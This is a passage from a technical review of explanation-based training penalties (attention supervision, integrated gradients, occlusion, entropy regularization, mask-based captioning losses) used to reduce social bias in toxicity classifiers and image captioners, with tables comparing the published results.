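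| Method | "damn" | "Muslims" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Gradient × input gives scores near zero because the classifier is nearly certain. Occlusion gives "Muslims" a low score because "damn" keeps the probability at 88% when "Muslims" is removed. Yet the classifier would give "Muslims make good coffee" a probability of 73%. A squared penalty on "Muslims" would be about 0.0001 with gradient × input and 0.18 with integrated gradients, so how strongly training acts on the same fault would depend heavily on the method.

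Much of this disagreement comes from converting the logit to a probability. If the four methods explain the logit instead, they all give "damn" a score of 5 and "Muslims" a score of 4, because this logit is a plain sum. A deep network's logit isn't a plain sum, so explaining it would remove only part of the disagreement.

### What the methods cost

Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to explain one text with BERT and with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters.

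| Method | BERT, seconds | BERT, GB | Qwen3-4B, seconds | Qwen3-4B, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 16.6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 19.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 | 1.78 | 101.7 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 | 4.20 | 15.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 | 1.37 | 20.0 |

Integrated gradients needed two processors for Qwen3-4B, even with a memory-saving technique. These figures cover only producing an explanation, and training on one takes more computing resources. Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients in only one of their training experiments, on racial bias in BERT. They left out KernelSHAP because it isn't easy to differentiate, although they cite an earlier study by Hickey and colleagues that trained a model with Shapley-based scores.

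Occlusion takes much less compute in training when all the identity words are masked together, because each text then needs only one extra run of the model. But occlusion was sensitive to the weight of the penalty. Wang and colleagues searched weights from 0.002 to 0.01 for occlusion and from 0.01 to 100 for the other methods.

### Attention weights

BERT and most other current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every word's representation takes in information from the other words, and attention weights set the proportions. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If aᵢ is the weight on word i and vᵢ is the information taken from it, the result is:

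output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own attention weights. BERT adds a marker at the start of the text and bases its classification on the marker's final representation. Researchers who use attention as an explanation therefore often look at the weights from this marker to the words.

Attention is convenient for training because the network already computes attention weights, and a penalty on them needs only the ordinary gradient. But a weight measures only how much of a word's information a head takes in, and the word's effect on the output also depends on what that information is. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 and information that would add 0.1 to the toxicity logit at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and information that would add 5. The first word adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.5, so the second has a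 larger effect despite getting less attention.

Ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a network, have found such mismatches in practice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention heads that put high weights on neighbouring words but were among the least important when removed. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that attention is also harder to trace back to particular words in later layers, because each representation already contains information from many words.

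The best-known objection to treating attention as an explanation comes from Jain and Wallace. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they found very different sets of attention weights that produced equivalent predictions, and argued that no single set could therefore be the explanation. Critics replied that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) adds that the other parameters develop together with the attention weights, so changing the attention weights alone results in a network that training would never have produced.

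Attention can also pass a faithfulness test. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts time series from several variables. Removing the three variables with the least attention barely changed the model's errors, so its developers concluded that the attention weights were faithful. Whether attention is a good explanation therefore depends on the network.

The reply to Jain and Wallace is less helpful to someone training a model with an explanation penalty than to someone reading an explanation. If many sets of attention weights give the same predictions, training can move attention to the approved words without changing the predictions.

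### The first attempt to reduce bias with trained attention

*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Outreach workers hoped to identify aggressive posts and intervene before violence, but a false alarm could lead to a young Black or Latino person being treated as a threat. The dataset had 329 aggressive tweets, 734 expressing loss and 3,873 others.

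The researchers used occlusion and found that an existing classifier often relied on words such as "a" and "on". Such words were among the two most influential in more than 10% of the tweets it classified as aggressive. Inserting "a" into other tweets changed the classification of about 3% of them from non-aggressive to aggressive, and inserting "on" did so for about 5%.

Experts then marked the smallest set of words that made each tweet aggressive. They could do this for 274 of the 329 tweets, since the rest depended on context outside the text. The researchers turned the marks into a target distribution, A*, which divides the attention equally among the d marked words: 1/d for each of them and 0 for all others. They added the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the network's attention, A, to the loss, with a weight of 4:

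penalty = Σᵢ A*ᵢ log (A*ᵢ / Aᵢ)

When two words are marked, the target weight for each is 0.5. If the network gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty is 1.26, and if it gives them 0.4 each, the penalty is 0.22. Weights of 0.8 and 0.1 produce a penalty of 0.57, even though they put more total attention on the marked words (0.9) than two weights of 0.4 do (0.8). The loss therefore also penalizes the network for weighting the marked words unequally, although the experts never said the words were equally important.

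The researchers trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, both with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the average F1 score from 68.0 to 69.8, and the score for aggressive tweets from 38.4 to 43.0. In 69% of tweets, up from 50%, the most influential word was one that the experts had marked. This increase is better evidence than a change in attention would be, because the researchers measured influence with occlusion, which the loss did not act on.

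They also inserted each of six common words into 800 tweets. The penalty reduced the average number of these 4,800 insertions that made the network switch to "aggressive" from 131 to 80. This reduction of about 40% is useful but smaller than the paper's claim to "drastically reduce bias" suggests. One reason could be that an LSTM's representation of each word also carries information from earlier words, so "on" can still influence the result when it gets little attention. The study measured bias as reliance on irrelevant words and didn't compare errors between racial or other groups.

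### Supervised Rational Attention

Later work on attention supervision has often used HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 20,148 English posts from several platforms. Annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and highlighted the words that led them to choose either of the last two labels. Mathew and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to match its attention to the highlights.

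Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, revisited the idea with a method called Supervised Rational Attention, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The reference rationale r gives each word a 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything in the post chose it, and a 0 otherwise. For a post with L words, the penalty is the mean squared difference between r and the attention a:

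penalty = (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Attention weights add up to 1, so they can't exactly match a reference with several 1s. The closest match gives each highlighted word an equal share, which is also the target Zhong and colleagues used. The squared difference penalizes very low attention on a highlighted word less than the divergence does, because the divergence grows without limit as that attention approaches zero.

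Eilertsen and colleagues applied the explanation penalty to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads and only to offensive or hateful posts, so it did not act on harmless posts, where identity words cause false alarms. Annotators' highlights can also include identity words. In a post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the annotators highlighted "refugees", so the penalty encouraged attention to that word.

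The table compares the method with Mathew and colleagues' attention-supervised BERT and with a control in which the penalty's weight, λ, is 0. (The figures for λ = 10 are from the main experiment, and those for 0 and 100 are from a separate test of different weights.)

| Measure on HateXplain | Mathew and colleagues | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.698 | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
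| F1, averaged over classes | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| Highlights overlapping by more than half (IoU F1) | 0.120 | 0.019 | 0.539 | 0.572 |
| Match of individual words (token F1) | 0.411 | 0.122 | 0.651 | 0.678 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.807 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.716 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.835 | 0.820 |

The last three rows measure fairness, and higher values are better. Subgroup AUC is the chance that the model ranks a toxic post that mentions a group above a normal post that mentions it. BPSN compares normal posts that mention a group with toxic posts that don't, so false alarms lower it. BNSP compares toxic posts that mention a group with normal posts that don't, so missed toxic posts lower it. Each figure combines the results for several groups.

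Eilertsen and colleagues emphasise that BNSP improved from 0.763 in Mathew and colleagues' model to 0.835 in theirs. However, the control reached 0.817 without attention supervision, so most of that difference must have another cause. The penalty greatly changed the match with human highlights but barely affected the fairness scores. A 2022 method by Kim, Lee and Sohn first trains BERT to predict the highlighted words and then to classify posts. It had better scores on all three fairness measures (0.815, 0.748 and 0.854), although its IoU F1 was only 0.141.

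The faithfulness results are also mixed. Removing the highlighted words reduced the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT's attention, which suggests that the new highlights were slightly less important to the prediction. But the model stayed as confident when given only the highlighted words, while ordinary BERT's confidence fell by 0.057 in the same test.

Individual posts show that attention and decisions can be only loosely connected. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, but the model still correctly classified the post as normal. For the post about refugees, supervision moved the model's attention to the words the annotators had marked and raised its probability of hate speech from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose the wrong label, "offensive".

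The choice of head made little difference, with IoU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551 for all 12 heads in the layer. Eilertsen and colleagues present this as robustness. The same result would also be expected if nearly any head could learn to copy the highlights while the rest of the network made the decision much as before.

The results were similar for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments with two classes. As λ rose from 0 to 100, IoU F1 went from 0 to 0.751, while classification F1 went from 0.903 to 0.905. At λ = 10, the main experiment had an accuracy of 0.907 and an IoU F1 of 0.716.

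Some of the model's apparent errors on HateXplain may be due to problems with the dataset's labels. Two researchers reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts where the model disagreed with the label, and judged 335 of those labels problematic. Removing those 335 posts raised the model's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.796. But the score was bound to rise, because the researchers reviewed only posts that had been counted as errors.

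Attention penalties can still change a model's decisions. They were among the more effective methods in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which lowered attention to identity words instead of raising it on highlighted words. But after this training, attention was much worse at identifying the remaining biased predictions, while occlusion and most L2-based scores could still identify them. A developer who trains on attention should therefore check the result with a different kind of attribution.

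## Reducing reliance on identity words and gender cues

One direct way to use an explanation penalty against social bias is to list identity words and set the reference attribution of each to zero. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did this for a network that detects toxic Wikipedia comments. Their loss compares each word's integrated-gradients score, aᵢ, with a target, tᵢ:

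loss = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

The target score is 0 for identity words and the current score for every other word, so only identity words can add to the penalty.

With ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. The table also includes a simpler remedy that replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. The last three rows come from artificial sentences, which Liu and Avci made by filling templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity words. Each gap is the sum, over all identity words, of the absolute difference between that word's error rate and the overall error rate.

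| Measure | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all real comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1, real comments with identity words | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| AUC, artificial sentences | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| False positive gap, artificial sentences | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| False negative gap, artificial sentences | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The placeholder always makes both gaps zero, because the network then receives the same sentence whatever the group. The penalty reduced them almost to zero without the placeholder's loss in F1. The penalty had a much smaller effect on real comments. Among those with identity words, wrongly flagged comments fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the total, while missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. Liu and Avci relied mainly on the artificial sentences because the real comments have the same skewed distribution as the training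 data.

They chose a λ of one million based on the F1 score on held-out comments, without using a fairness measure. The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser approximation of the integral. A faster option was to train the classifier normally, then add the penalty for two more passes through the data. This reduced the gaps on the artificial sentences almost as much (to 0.00 and 0.19), but F1 on real comments with identity words fell to 0.660.

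Liu and Avci also used the loss to increase the network's reliance on known toxic words, by giving those words a target attribution of 1. This helped considerably when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. The main drawback they acknowledged for the fairness version is that the network also learns to ignore identity words used as insults.

### Penalising the word but not its context

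Hate speech often depends on how a group's name combines with the words around it, and a penalty on occlusion scores can suppress the effect of that combination as well as the effect of the name alone. Suppose a classifier gives "refugees are rats" a hate score of 4, which falls to 1 when a blank replaces "refugees". The occlusion score for "refugees" is the difference, 3, but much of it comes from "refugees" and "rats" appearing together, which is a good reason to flag the sentence. Penalising the whole 3 would push the classifier to ignore whom the insult targets.

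Kennedy and colleagues used an attribution called sampling and occlusion to separate the two effects. A language model replaces the words near the group's name with other plausible words, producing sentences such as "refugees are here" and "refugees are tired". The attribution is the average drop in the score when a blank replaces the name in these sentences:

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

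Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". If the average drop is 0.5, only that 0.5 counts as the effect of the name itself. The loss adds α φ(w)² for each group name w in the text.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They took 25 group names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront from the words that a linear classifier weighted most heavily. To count false alarms, they ran the classifiers on New York Times articles containing these words (12,500 for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront) and assumed that none were hateful, apart from quotations. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

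| Training | Gab F1 | Gab model: news articles flagged | Stormfront F1 | Stormfront model: news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

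On Gab, the stronger penalty cut false alarms by more than half, about as much as deleting the names did, but preserved more of the ability to detect hate. The weaker penalty had the highest F1 but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. F1 varied by up to about three points between runs, so the evidence that the penalty improves detection is weaker than the evidence that it reduces false alarms. The plain occlusion penalty lost more F1 than the sampled version at a similar false alarm rate, which supports separating a name from its context.

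Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by importance before and after training. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "punished" rose by several hundred. But this ranking uses the same attribution they penalised, so the news articles are better evidence.

### Training without a list of identity words

A list protects only the groups that its authors thought of. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to avoid this by discouraging BERT from relying on any single word. Their method uses entropy to measure how evenly BERT spreads each word's attention over the text:

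Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

With four words, the entropy is 1.39 if each gets a quarter of the attention and 0.17 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each. The method averages the attention over heads, rescales it, and computes the average entropy in each layer. The loss subtracts the sum of these averages, multiplied by a weight, so that training favours evenly spread attention. (The rescaling is a second softmax, which makes the weights much more alike. In the 97% example it raises the entropy from 0.17 to 1.28, so the penalty distinguishes less sharply between narrow and broad attention than the formula suggests.)

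This explanation penalty doesn't use a reference rationale. It is based only on the assumption that a decision should depend on many words, not on a judgement about which words are acceptable reasons. Attanasio and colleagues compared it with the word-list penalty of Kennedy and colleagues on three datasets, measuring subgroup AUC on artificial sentences and F1 on real test posts.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary BERT | Word-list penalty | Entropy penalty |
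|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts about women | Subgroup AUC | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| | F1 | 0.696 | 0.574 | 0.709 |
| Italian posts about women | Subgroup AUC | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| | F1 | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| English posts about many groups | Subgroup AUC | 0.694 | 0.562 | 0.743 |
| | F1 | 0.647 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

The entropy penalty has the best figure in every row, but some of the comparisons mean little. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so none of the Italian classifiers could tell hateful artificial sentences from harmless ones. In the third dataset, 88% of the test posts are hateful, and a program that called every post hateful would also get an F1 of about 0.83. The most informative test is the English posts about women, where the entropy penalty was slightly better than the word list on subgroup AUC and slightly worse on the other two AUC measures (0.752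 against 0.766 for both).

Attanasio and colleagues then removed "woman" and "women" from the word list to imitate an incomplete one, and subgroup AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.686. They take this as a serious weakness of word lists, and a developer who forgot those words would lose the benefit. But the score also fell below ordinary BERT's 0.710, which is unexpected because a penalty that omits those words should have little effect on how the model treats them. Random variation may be part of the reason, since results varied far more between runs with the word-list method than with the entropy penalty.

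Later evidence for the entropy penalty is weaker. When Wang and colleagues applied it to BERT and a similar language model, RoBERTa, it reduced average individual unfairness in half of their comparisons on one dataset and in only 17% of them on another.

Another way to do without a list is to learn from data which words reveal the sensitive attribute. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, did this with 393,423 short biographies, from which a classifier had to predict one of 28 professions. They first trained a network to select the words that best predict a person's gender. A second network then selected words for predicting the profession and passed only those words to the classifier. Each word therefore has two scores, called energies, one for gender and one for the profession:

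energy = −log(1 − probability that the network selects the word)

A word that the network selects with a probability of 0.9 has an energy of 2.30, and one with a probability of 0.1 has an energy of 0.11. If a word's gender energy, eᵇ, exceeds a threshold A, the loss adds a penalty that includes its profession energy, eᵗ:

penalty = eᵗ + (eᵇ − A)

The gender network doesn't change during this stage, so the part in brackets is a constant and has no effect on training. The penalty is therefore the same for every word above the threshold, however strongly the word reveals gender. The profession network can still select such a word if it is needed for the prediction.

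He and colleagues illustrate the need for this exception with the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing". Without "congressman", a classifier might label the man a singer. In another example, "professor" often predicts gender, but "teaches" and "NYU" indicate the same profession without revealing gender. Unlike the word-list penalties, the method can thus act on proxies that nobody has marked.

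| Biographies | Accuracy | Gender gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, ordinary training | 0.813 | 0.184 |
| Adversarial training, which hides gender from a second network | 0.361 | 0.057 |
| Iterative projection, which removes gender from the internal representation | 0.752 | 0.095 |
| He and colleagues | 0.796 | 0.054 |

The gap is the root mean square, over professions, of the difference between the true positive rates for men and women. It fell by about 70%, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. This is some of the strongest evidence from work on text that constraining a model's reasons can improve outcomes, because the training loss included no measure of unequal errors. The method required gender labels to train the first network.

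For toxicity detection, the method kept F1 at 0.73 while making it harder to predict gender from the selected words. He et al. didn't report whether errors became more equal in that task. Which words the method stops using depends on the choice of sensitive attribute. In one example, a comment about admitting refugees, it stopped using "lip", which it associated with women, but kept "homosexuals". They argue that "homosexuals" often appears in homophobic comments and so helps to detect toxicity. Liu and Avci, by contrast, designed their penalty to suppress such associations between identity words and toxicity.

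### One penalty, several attributions and two datasets

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two datasets of online comments, Civil Comments and one from Jigsaw. They studied race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). Each comment they used mentioned only one of the groups being compared. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be legitimate evidence of toxicity. For each dataset, they trained on 8,000 comments each for race and gender, and 6,300 for religion.

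The study covers five models but uses an explanation penalty only with BERT and RoBERTa. The other three, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, classified comments by answering a prompt. The penalty is the average attribution of the identity words in a comment, multiplied by a weight, α. Wang and colleagues computed attributions with gradients, gradient × input, occlusion and several versions of attention, including attention flow, which traces attention back through the layers to the original words.

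To choose α, they trained a model at each of five values and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data. Fairness is 100 minus the unfairness measure. For example, with an accuracy of 80 and a gap of 10 points, fairness is 90 and the harmonic mean is 84.7. They chose α separately for each of four unfairness measures: the gaps between groups in accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, and average individual unfairness.

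The gap in false negative rates fell substantially for race, gender and religion. The accuracy gap also fell considerably for gender, as did average individual unfairness for race. All three gaps fell for religion. Most methods reduced the gender gaps in accuracy and false negative rates with little or no loss of accuracy, and penalising the L1 norm of the gradient increased accuracy. Results were similar across both models and both datasets. Attention and attention flow worked especially well in BERT, while the L2 version of gradient × input and the attention methods gave the most reliable balance of fairness and accuracy overall.

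False positives, the problem that first drew attention to these classifiers, were not among the consistent improvements for race and gender. Ordinary BERT's gaps in false positive rates on Civil Comments were only 0.50 points for race and 0.03 for gender, so there was little to correct. But a penalty can also create a gap. The table shows the results for racial bias in BERT when the penalty used the L1 version of integrated gradients. Accuracy with ordinary training was 78.97%.

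| Measure used to choose α | Unfairness, ordinary training | Unfairness, with penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |

The penalty cut the gap in missed toxic comments by three quarters, but the gaps in accuracy and false positives at least doubled. With the penalty, the last two rows are identical, which may be a copying error in the paper, but the L2 version also widened both gaps, to 3.42 and 3.67. The harmonic mean, which balances fairness and accuracy, improved only for false negatives and was slightly better in the ordinary model for the other three measures.

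These results don't show what the explanation penalty can do alone, because Wang and colleagues used a fairness measure to choose its weight. Calculating that measure requires validation data with known group membership, which is much of the information a fairness penalty would use. Dimanov and colleagues had earlier chosen the weight of a similar penalty by accuracy and found that the penalty could make both accuracy and fairness worse. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing the weight by fairness. They also chose it separately for each measure, so the improvements may come from different models. A developer can deploy only one of these models, and its gaps on the other measures may be larger.

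### Adding ordinary debiasing

Wang and colleagues also tested six debiasing methods that don't penalise attributions on listed words, including the entropy penalty. None improved every fairness measure. They then combined a penalty on gradient × input with three methods that change the training data. "Group balance" equalises the number of comments about each group, "group-class balance" also equalises the share of toxic comments, and "swapped copies" adds the copies described earlier, in which group words are swapped. The table shows average individual unfairness for BERT.

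| Training data | Race: data method alone | Race: with L1 penalty | Race: with L2 penalty | Gender: data method alone | Gender: with L1 penalty | Gender: with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 1.473 | 2.760 | – | 0.553 | 0.639 |
| Group balance | 4.504 | 0.012 | 2.162 | 0.599 | 0.005 | 0.308 |
| Group-class balance | 3.048 | 0.000 | 2.110 | 0.837 | 0.001 | 0.546 |
| Swapped copies | 0.548 | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.489 | 0.001 | 0.368 |

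All 12 combinations had lower individual unfairness than either of their parts. With the L1 penalty, swapping the group barely changed predictions. However, a network that ignored every identity word would also score zero, as the placeholder did in Liu and Avci's experiment. Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for the combinations, so it is unclear whether accuracy and the gaps between groups also improved.

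They also found that an incomplete word list did less harm than Attanasio and colleagues' experiment suggests. For gender, they penalised only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured bias with 222 words for each gender. Bias fell slightly less than with the full list, and accuracy was slightly higher. Their shorter list kept pronouns, which are among the most common signs of gender in a comment, whereas Attanasio and colleagues removed the words that appeared in their test sentences.

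In all three larger language models, simply adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced average individual unfairness for race, gender and religion on both datasets. For Qwen3-4B on Civil Comments, it fell from 2.55 to 2.02 for race and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion, although the gap in accuracy between religions rose from 17.4 to 19.3 points. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) argues that debiasing models of this kind by further training has become increasingly impractical because of the time and computing power it needs. It instead uses integrated gradients to find the neurons behind a biased output and then intervenes on those neurons, without using the attributions in a training loss.

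### Gender in image captions

An image model can rely on a photograph's surroundings the way a text model relies on identity words. COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, has about three times as many pictures of men as of women, and the imbalance is larger for some objects. Among pictures with a surfboard and people of only one gender, about 90% show men. A captioning model can therefore learn to write "man" when a picture contains a surfboard.

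Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, addressed this with person masks, outlines that separate each person from the background. They filled the outlined area with the picture's average colour, so that only the surroundings remained visible. One loss term, the Appearance Confusion Loss, applies to this altered picture, I′, and penalises any preference for one gender:

confusion = | P("woman" given I′) − P("man" given I′) |

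The other new term, the Confident Loss, applies to the original picture, I. For a picture of a woman it is:

P("man" given I) / (P("woman" given I) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, this loss is 0.4. It is also 0.4 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.86. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of "man" to "woman", the model can use "person" when its gender prediction is uncertain. The full method, called Equalizer, adds the Confident Loss and ten times the Appearance Confusion Loss to the usual captioning loss.

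The person mask is a reference rationale, but the loss doesn't use attributions. Burns and colleagues chose not to rely on the model to explain itself accurately during training, because explaining visual decisions was still an open research problem. They trained on the model's behaviour when the evidence was hidden and used attributions only for testing. Dembinsky and colleagues later found that training on masked images improved decisions more than penalising attributions did, which supports that choice.

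Equalizer reduced the share of pictures captioned with the wrong gender from 12.8% to 7.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the share fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The next table breaks down the first result and adds a later study, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020). The two studies used different models and test pictures, so figures should be compared only within each study. All values are percentages.

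| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burns and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Confident Loss only | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 46.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
| Both (Equalizer) | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |
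| **Tang and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 53.2 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 62.7 | 4.4 | 32.9 |
| Attention penalty with masks only | 57.3 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 68.3 | 8.6 | 23.1 |
| Self-guidance | 62.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 77.3 | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Self-guidance and masks | 64.1 | 13.1 | 22.8 | 75.3 | 4.0 | 20.7 |

Equalizer cut the error for women by more than half. It also made captions more cautious, and the share of men it correctly described as men fell by 16 percentage points. Most of the reduction in errors came from the Confident Loss, which doesn't use the masks. Alone, this loss lowered the overall error to 7.6%, compared with 7.0% for the full method. The masks made more difference on the test set with equal numbers of men and women, where they lowered the error from 10.1% to 8.1%.

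Two further tests suggest that the model still inferred gender from the surroundings. When Burns and colleagues hid the person, Equalizer wrote "man" almost twice as often as "woman", compared with 3.45 times as often without the confusion term. They also covered small squares of each picture in turn to find the area that most affected the gender word. For pictures of men, that area lay on the person in 51.1% of cases, compared with 40.4% with ordinary training and 17.5% for a random point.

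Tang and colleagues tried to reduce the need for masks. Their self-guidance method finds the area that the model attends to when it writes a gender word, erases that area, and trains the model to describe what is left with a neutral word such as "person". If the model has been relying on a skateboard, the erased picture no longer contains the skateboard, and the model can't reproduce the rest of the caption. The loss therefore favours attending to the person. A second version adds masks for 10% of the pictures and a penalty on attention outside the person. (The formula in the paper has the mask the wrong way round and would penalise attention on the person, but the description and results indicate the opposite.)

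Their comparison directly tests whether moving attention changes decisions. The attention penalty alone raised the share of attention on the person from 23.4% to 29.0%, while self-guidance raised it only to 25.6%. Yet self-guidance reduced errors for women by twice as much, and the attention penalty almost doubled errors for men. Training the model on what to write once the evidence was gone seems to have mattered more than moving its attention. Combining self-guidance with the attention penalty gave the lowest error rates, with almost no loss in the standard measures of caption quality.

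Those quality measures would not have revealed the problem. Tang and colleagues found that one model with good scores described 26.8% of women as men. Three models trained directly to improve a quality score made more errors about women, by an average of 5.1 points. Equalising the number of men and women in the training pictures barely helped in either study, probably because particular objects still appeared more often with one gender.

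A person mask also doesn't specify which evidence on the person the model may use. Burns and colleagues note that their model can use clothing, such as a dress, and that this may be inappropriate in some applications. The same problem arises within faces. *FairNVT* (2026) reduces bias in image classifiers by injecting noise, and one of its tests is to recognise smiles without relying on gender. Its heat maps centre on the mouth and cheeks, which the paper takes as a sign that the model depends less on gender cues. But lipstick and beards appear in the same area, and a heat map can't show whether the model is using them or the smile.

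## Making explanations match across groups

In most of the methods so far, the reference rationale came from people or a second model, but it can also come from the model itself. Training then compares the model's explanations for one group with its explanations for another and penalises the difference, so nobody has to mark the right reasons.

The aim is procedural fairness, meaning that the model reaches its decisions in the same way for every group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of a lender that judges men mainly by their credit scores and women mainly by their employment history. If it approved the same share of each, it would satisfy demographic parity despite this difference. Equalising outcomes may also create such differences. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* (2024) reports that methods that equalise outcomes can make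 a network behave differently towards majority and minority groups.

### Consistent reasons can still be bad ones

Matching explanations across groups can make a model's reasons consistent, but it can't make them good. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant who lives in a certain district and accepts everyone else. If 70% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live there, the model misses demographic parity by 50 percentage points, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

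Some measures of procedural fairness would give this lender a perfect score. In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain each decision twice, once for each value of the sensitive attribute, with all other inputs unchanged, and add up the changes in the attributions. Changing an applicant's race in the data doesn't change the postcode, so the lender would score a perfect 0. Germino and colleagues combine this measure with demographic parity and accuracy in one loss, because they found shortcomings in optimising for only one kind of fairness.

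Models can also have consistent explanations and unequal outcomes on real data. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) select 100 pairs of similar people from two groups, compute Shapley-based attributions, and run a statistical test for differences between the groups' explanations. They count a model as procedurally fair if the p-value is above 0.05. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend, an ordinary network passed the test with a p-value of 0.619. Yet the share of people predicted to reoffend differed by 23.9 percentage points between Black defendants and others, compared with a 13.2-point difference in recorded reoffending.

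A high p-value is also weak evidence of consistency, because it means only that the test found no difference. With too few pairs, the test missed the bias in some models that the researchers had deliberately made unfair. They concluded that consistent reasons and equal outcomes sometimes go together and sometimes conflict. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) examines this relationship in more detail.

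### FAIRER: matching the parts of the network

FAIRER, the 2023 method by Li and colleagues, compares how much each parameter of the network matters for each group, instead of comparing attributions for the inputs. To measure this for a parameter wₖ, they set it to zero and square the change in the group's loss:

cₖ(group) = (group's loss − group's loss without wₖ)²

The parity score of the parameter is the squared difference between the groups:

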